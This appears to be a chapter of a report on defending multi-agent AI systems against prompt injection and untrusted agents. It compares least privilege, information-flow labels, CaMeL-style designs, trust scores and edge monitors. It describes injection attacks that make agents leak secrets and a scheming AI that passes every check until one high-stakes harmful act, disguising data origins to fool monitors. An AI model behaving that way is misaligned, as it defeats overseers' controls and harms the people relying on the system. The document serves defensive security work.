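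## What limits the damage when a verified request is still harmful?

The coding agent's flawed change to the payment program passes every identity check, so the operators have to limit what a permitted change can do. They could let the agent write changes but have someone else release them. They could also ask the bank to cap payments to new accounts at $500 each and 20 a day. The flaw could then divert at most $10,000 a day to new accounts, and the total loss would depend on how soon somebody noticed.

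### Least privilege and privilege separation

The bank's limits apply the principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the permissions its job requires. Hardy's compiler broke this principle because it needed to write to only one statistics file but was allowed to write to the whole directory. Having someone else release the changes is an example of privilege separation, in which engineers divide a job among parts with different permissions so that no single part can do all the harm the whole system could.

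In a group of agents, least privilege starts with giving each agent its own identity. If ten agents share one account, the account needs every permission that any of them needs, so all ten agents have all of those permissions.

Operators can give each agent only the tools its role requires. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. The retrieval agent can search documents but not run code, and the code agent can run calculations but not open the compliance databases. A gateway outside the models enforces these limits, so nothing an agent writes can override them.

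Some permissions are much more dangerous in combination. Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instructions, find a secret and send it out. The Frontier Model Forum reports a proposal, which it credits to Meta, that no agent should have all three at once. For an email agent, this could mean reading only messages from trusted senders, seeing only part of the inbox or writing only to approved recipients.

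The operator has to apply that rule to each agent's effective authority, not just to its own abilities. Suppose one agent reads outsiders' email, another holds customer records and a third can send messages outside the company. Each has one of the three abilities, but if they carry out one another's requests, the group has all three. The operator then has to cut or check at least one of the links between the agents.

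### Tracking where information came from

Information-flow control lets a system refuse an action because of the data that influenced it, even if the agent has permission to take the action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain how this works for AI agents:

1. **Label the data.** Software marks each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and as public or secret, when it enters the system.
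2. **Carry the labels along.** Anything produced from several pieces of data takes the stricter label of each kind. A summary of a trusted, secret file and an untrusted, public web page is therefore untrusted and secret.
3. **Check each tool call.** An action with consequences may go ahead if only trusted data influenced the decision to take it. For some tools that send data out, the rule is instead that every recipient must be allowed to read the data.
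4. **Refuse or ask.** If a call fails its check, the software blocks it or asks a person to approve it.

*SPA* (2026) traces the two kinds of label to classical computer security, where the Bell–LaPadula model protects secrets and the Biba model keeps unreliable data from influencing important actions.

Suppose a maintainer asks the repair agent to fix a bug. The agent reads a stranger's bug report, so its later decisions count as untrusted. It then reads a password, so whatever it writes after that counts as secret. If it tries to post a public comment, the software blocks it, because the stranger may have prompted the comment and the public isn't allowed to see the password. The software doesn't need to recognize an attack in the text, and it would block even a comment that said only "fixed".

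### How CaMeL uses labels

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, reduces such needless refusals by dividing the work between two models. Willison gives the example of a user who wants the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a meeting reminder (*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that fetches the email, gets the address from it and sends the reminder. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. A separate program runs these steps and records that the address came from the email. The rule for sending email requires a trusted recipient, so the reminder goes out if the address is known. Otherwise, the software can ask the user.

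Willison had proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023, without labels recording where data came from. In that version, text hidden in the email could not add steps to the plan, but it could make the quarantined model return the wrong address. CaMeL closes this gap by labelling the address with its source.

CaMeL's security results have been consistently strong, but estimates of how many tasks it can complete vary widely. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security on AgentDojo, a common test of agents under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites an earlier figure of 67%. In *SecureClaw*'s (2026) rerun of the released code on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL finished only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

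*MetaPermit* (2026) found a likely reason for such low scores. With the model used in that comparison, CaMeL's programs often fetched the right information and then stopped before doing what the user had asked. Both papers promote rival designs, which left little reason to tune CaMeL. But their results show that an agent can score zero successful attacks partly because it doesn't finish its work.

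CaMeL did worst on open-ended tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks in which an agent has to revise its plan after seeing new information, such as a checkout page that requires it to log in first. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main results, one of which, GPT-4o, completed 53% without a defence. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of replanning, which helps explain why CaMeL had looked so practical there. The researchers also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, so designs that rely on asking got no credit for it.

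### What has followed CaMeL

Later designs try to keep the protection while letting the agent adapt. FIDES, from Microsoft, plans one step at a time. It can look at hidden data when necessary, but its decisions after that count as untrusted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two systems that track influence in more detail, one of which checks whether an untrusted source affected the details of a sensitive tool call.

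*APPA* (2026) replaces outright refusal with ways for the agent to recover and continue. The agent completed 64% to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. If those runs were independent, up to about 0.2% of similar attacks could still succeed, and attackers who adapted to the defence might succeed more often.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. The privileged model had to plan for screens it would never see, so its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add steps to the plan, but a misleading screen could still send the agent down the wrong branch.

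In a group of agents, labels also spread from one agent to another. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this without language models. An agent that handled sensitive information, even just to forward it, kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task. The study measured the share of tool calls that a policy might block because they brought in sensitive information or took place under that label. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced this share but could not stop labels from spreading.

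Adding direct links between agents also helped keep labels from spreading, because fewer agents handled messages meant for others. But every direct link is another interface that an untrusted AI might exploit, which makes the system harder to defend. Twenty agents that can all contact one another have 190 links to monitor, compared with 20 if each talks only to an orchestrator.

A system can also approve a message's destination without checking its contents. Singh and Srinivasa studied a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. When they sealed off its network access, they saw no harm from attacks, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another. They then had a program outside the sealed environment deliver approved uploads. This let the reports through again, including secrets that the agent had added to them because of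 planted instructions.

The delivery program was a confused deputy because it used its own network access to send something the agent was not allowed to disclose. A check for known secrets missed altered copies of them. In a small follow-up, requiring a strict format for the report stopped both attacks but also rejected reports with harmless differences in layout. In a test of only four runs, a more tolerant version accepted the harmless reports and still stopped the attacks. These experiments show how such a design can fail, but they used a single model and so can't establish how often it will.

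### Four defences in a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy tested 14 routes by which planted text could make one of their six agents act outside its role. They tried 50 texts on each route with three models from 2024, and reported the highest success rate among the models. 31.2% of attempts succeeded when written instructions were the only protection. They then added four defences, first separately, then together.

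The table shows success rates by attack route. The overall rates for single defences are averages across the 14 routes, calculated from the category figures.

| Defence | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Misleading the orchestrator | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Filtering messages at each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18% |
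| Signing messages and recording their origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21% |
| Watching for unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 22% |
| Limiting tools by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 4.2% |

Filtering worked best on tool results, signing on messages between agents, and the other two defences against attempts to mislead the orchestrator, which is a good reason to combine them. Filtering had the largest effect on its own and tool limits had the smallest. That ranking might change if the attacker were an untrusted AI inside the system, because the attacker in this study controlled text that the agents read but not the agents themselves. For example, signing would not stop an untrusted AI that has its own valid key.

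Tool limits are more reliable, since even a fully compromised agent can't call a tool that the gateway denies it. But an agent that lacks a tool can still ask another agent to use it, and attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time with or without tool limits.

The combined result is less certain than it looks. The four category rates in the last row average 3.2%, not the 4.2% that Paul and Nandy report. Filtering also had no effect on messages between agents, which is odd because the filter was supposed to block overlong messages and one of the routes in that category relied on them. Paul and Nandy tested a single system with a fixed set of texts, and they note that attackers who adapt may succeed more often.

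The measured delay was about 5%, but the evaluation did not test whether the agents still completed their ordinary work. The filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless inputs. If that rate applies independently to each message, about 30% of jobs with 15 messages would have at least one false alarm.

### Permissions that depend on trust

Role limits stay the same however an agent behaves. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proposes adjusting an agent's permissions after every step according to a trust score. The score has five components: whether the agent's information is reliable, and whether the agent cooperates, keeps to its role, is accountable to others and follows the organization's rules.

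Each component rises when the agent passes a check and falls when it fails one. Older results gradually count for less, and failures count for more than successes. If an agent passes a share *p* of its checks, and each failure counts *w* times as much as a success, the component settles at:

**trust = *p* ÷ (*p* + *w*(1 − *p*))**

When failures count three times as much as passes, an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at a score of 0.75, and one that passes 30% settles at about 0.13. The combined score stays close to the weakest component, so an agent can't make up for unreliable information by being agreeable. It keeps a permission only while its combined score, and any component the permission requires, stay above minimums the operator sets.

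Nipu and colleagues prove that an agent loses its riskier permissions, no matter how cooperative it seems, if one component of its combined score falls far enough and all the other components depend on it. With five equally weighted components and the settings used in their test, if that component falls to 0.13, the combined score stays below about 0.17 and the agent loses every permission that requires a higher score.

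The proof assumes that each check gives useful evidence, that the operator knows which components depend on which others, and that the agent's change in behaviour shows up in one of those components. The test used a simulated agent without a language model. After 80 steps, the agent began failing most of its reliability checks but remained cooperative. It lost a risky permission about three steps later on average.

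A system that reacts this quickly might also remove an honest agent's permissions after a few unlucky failures. Under the paper's update rule, three steps would lower the reliability component only from about 0.75 to 0.68. The limit for the combined score was 0.55, so the score was probably close to the limit before the agent changed. The paper doesn't report how often honest agents would lose their permissions this way.

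A trust score would not stop an AI that passed every check and behaved well until the stakes were high. Every component of its score would stay high, so the theorem would not apply. One harmful action, such as sending a payment or publishing a secret, might be enough, and it could be finished before the score changed. Giving more power to agents with good records could even increase the damage, because the AI that waited longest would gain the most power. A trust score is still useful for agents that become unreliable or get caught misbehaving, but an operator worried about scheming also needs fixed limits that apply regardless of the score.

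### Which measures work against the agent itself?

Most of these measures protect a well-meaning agent from someone else's text. Kolluri and colleagues say that CaMeL, FIDES and their own design all trust the user, the planning model and the tools. If the planning model is the untrusted AI, it can write the harmful step into the plan.

However, these designs can protect a trusted AI from an untrusted one that sends it messages, by having the trusted AI's software treat those messages as untrusted data, like a stranger's email. This works only if the messages don't arrive in the position reserved for the user, where the planning model would take them as instructions. The trusted AI also can't accept tasks from the other AI in the normal way, and that restriction would remove much of the reason for connecting them.

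*Kairos* puts a monitor at the edge of a sealed environment, and every file change or network request that could affect the outside world has to pass through it. If the seal holds, even a hostile agent is guaranteed not to bypass the monitor. Deciding which actions to release is harder, because the decision depends on where the data came from, and a hostile agent could disguise its origin.

| Measure | Against text from an outsider | Against a hostile agent |
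|---|---|---|
| Tools limited by role, outside the model | Limits the damage | Limits the agent's own actions, but not what other agents do for it |
| No agent with all three risky abilities | Prevents theft through a single agent | Fails if agents can combine their abilities |
| Information-flow labels | Strong, if the labels and rules are right | Work if the agent only supplies data, but not if it writes the plan |
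| Filtering messages | Stops some attacks | Weaker, because the agent can try many wordings |
| Signed messages | Prevent forgery | Don't stop harmful requests from a genuine sender |
| Trust scores | Reduce access after failed checks | Fail if the agent passes every check |
| Monitor at the edge of a sealed environment | Can hold or refuse any outside action | Still controls every outside action, but may misjudge disguised data |

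The measures that work best against a hostile agent restrict which actions it can take. They are reliable because they don't depend on the agent's honesty or on understanding its text. They are also crude, since they can't distinguish a good code change from sabotage if the agent is allowed to make both.

### What industry and governments recommend

The Frontier Model Forum describes measures for each part of an agent system. It recommends narrow permissions and having a person confirm serious actions before they happen. It also suggests granting some permissions only when a task needs them and withdrawing them as soon as it ends. That is awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, because the agent would have to keep asking for the same permission.

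OWASP's top ten for agents lists the risks to look for, including the abuse of identities and privileges. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to groups of agents. OWASP's wider project on agent security came first, covering 65.3%. But according to the paper, no framework covers most of any single category of threat. These two statements can't both be true if they use the same measure. The researchers used generative AI to help draw up the list of threats, so the scores are best read as a rough ranking.

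The government advice is closer to ordinary cybersecurity. David C advises limiting the damage a confused model can do, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about shared keys and about agents that approve payments when an attacker prompts them to. The Forum, citing the US National Security Agency, adds that the controls in open standards such as MCP are only as secure as each developer's implementation.

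These sources mostly address outside attackers and honest mistakes. The Forum recognizes that agents inside an organization can be insider threats, and it says its measures may also help when an agent misreads what a user wants. Its advice to place limits outside the model's reasoning applies equally well to an untrusted AI. The Forum also advises filtering planted text and training models to resist it, but these measures offer less protection against an untrusted AI, which doesn't need planted text to cause harm.

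### Do tight limits remove the benefit of agents?

People use agents because they can handle work that nobody planned in detail, and limits that allow only planned actions may remove that benefit. The clearest example is CaMeL, which failed every open-ended task. Progent, a system that checks each tool call against written rules, barely affected usefulness on AgentDojo, but it cut GPT-4o's completion rate from 53% to 7% on Li and colleagues' harder tasks. It struggled to choose the right permissions from a larger set of tools, and its mistakes built up until it had blocked almost everything useful.

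Kolluri and colleagues reply that such comparisons are unfair to secure agents. Many ordinary agents ask a person to approve each action that has consequences, but tests usually count the completed tasks and not the approvals. The researchers compared agents that all asked for approval when needed. With one model, the ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across the completed tasks, an agent with labels needed 32 and FIDES needed 19, with similar completion rates. Without approvals, the researchers' own design completed 59% of tasks and the ordinary agent 24%.

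Kolluri and colleagues' design needs fewer approvals partly because a person can approve data instead of each action. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each of the ten actions. But a mistake can then do more harm, because a harmful instruction that the user overlooks in the email would count as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would stop harmful actions, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

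*Kairos* proposes delaying uncertain actions instead of refusing them. On AgentDojo, an agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks under a strict version of the monitor, which refused every action its rules could not approve. Under the full version, which held uncertain actions until a language model could judge them with more evidence, the agent completed 85.1%, about the same as with no defence. The full version also reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The strict version was no safer against those attacks, but it would be the better choice against an AI that could mislead the model judging the actions, which is the case that matters most here.

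*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which Willison quotes, proposes agents that can't solve arbitrary tasks, and argues that the added security is worth the lost flexibility. This is convincing for an agent that pays invoices, because its operators can list the steps in advance. But an agent that fixes bugs often can't know what to do until it has read the bug report. Its operators can let it investigate freely in an isolated copy of the code, with no secrets and no outside communication, and have a separate reviewer decide whether to use the result. A harmful fix can still get through if the reviewer doesn't recognize it.
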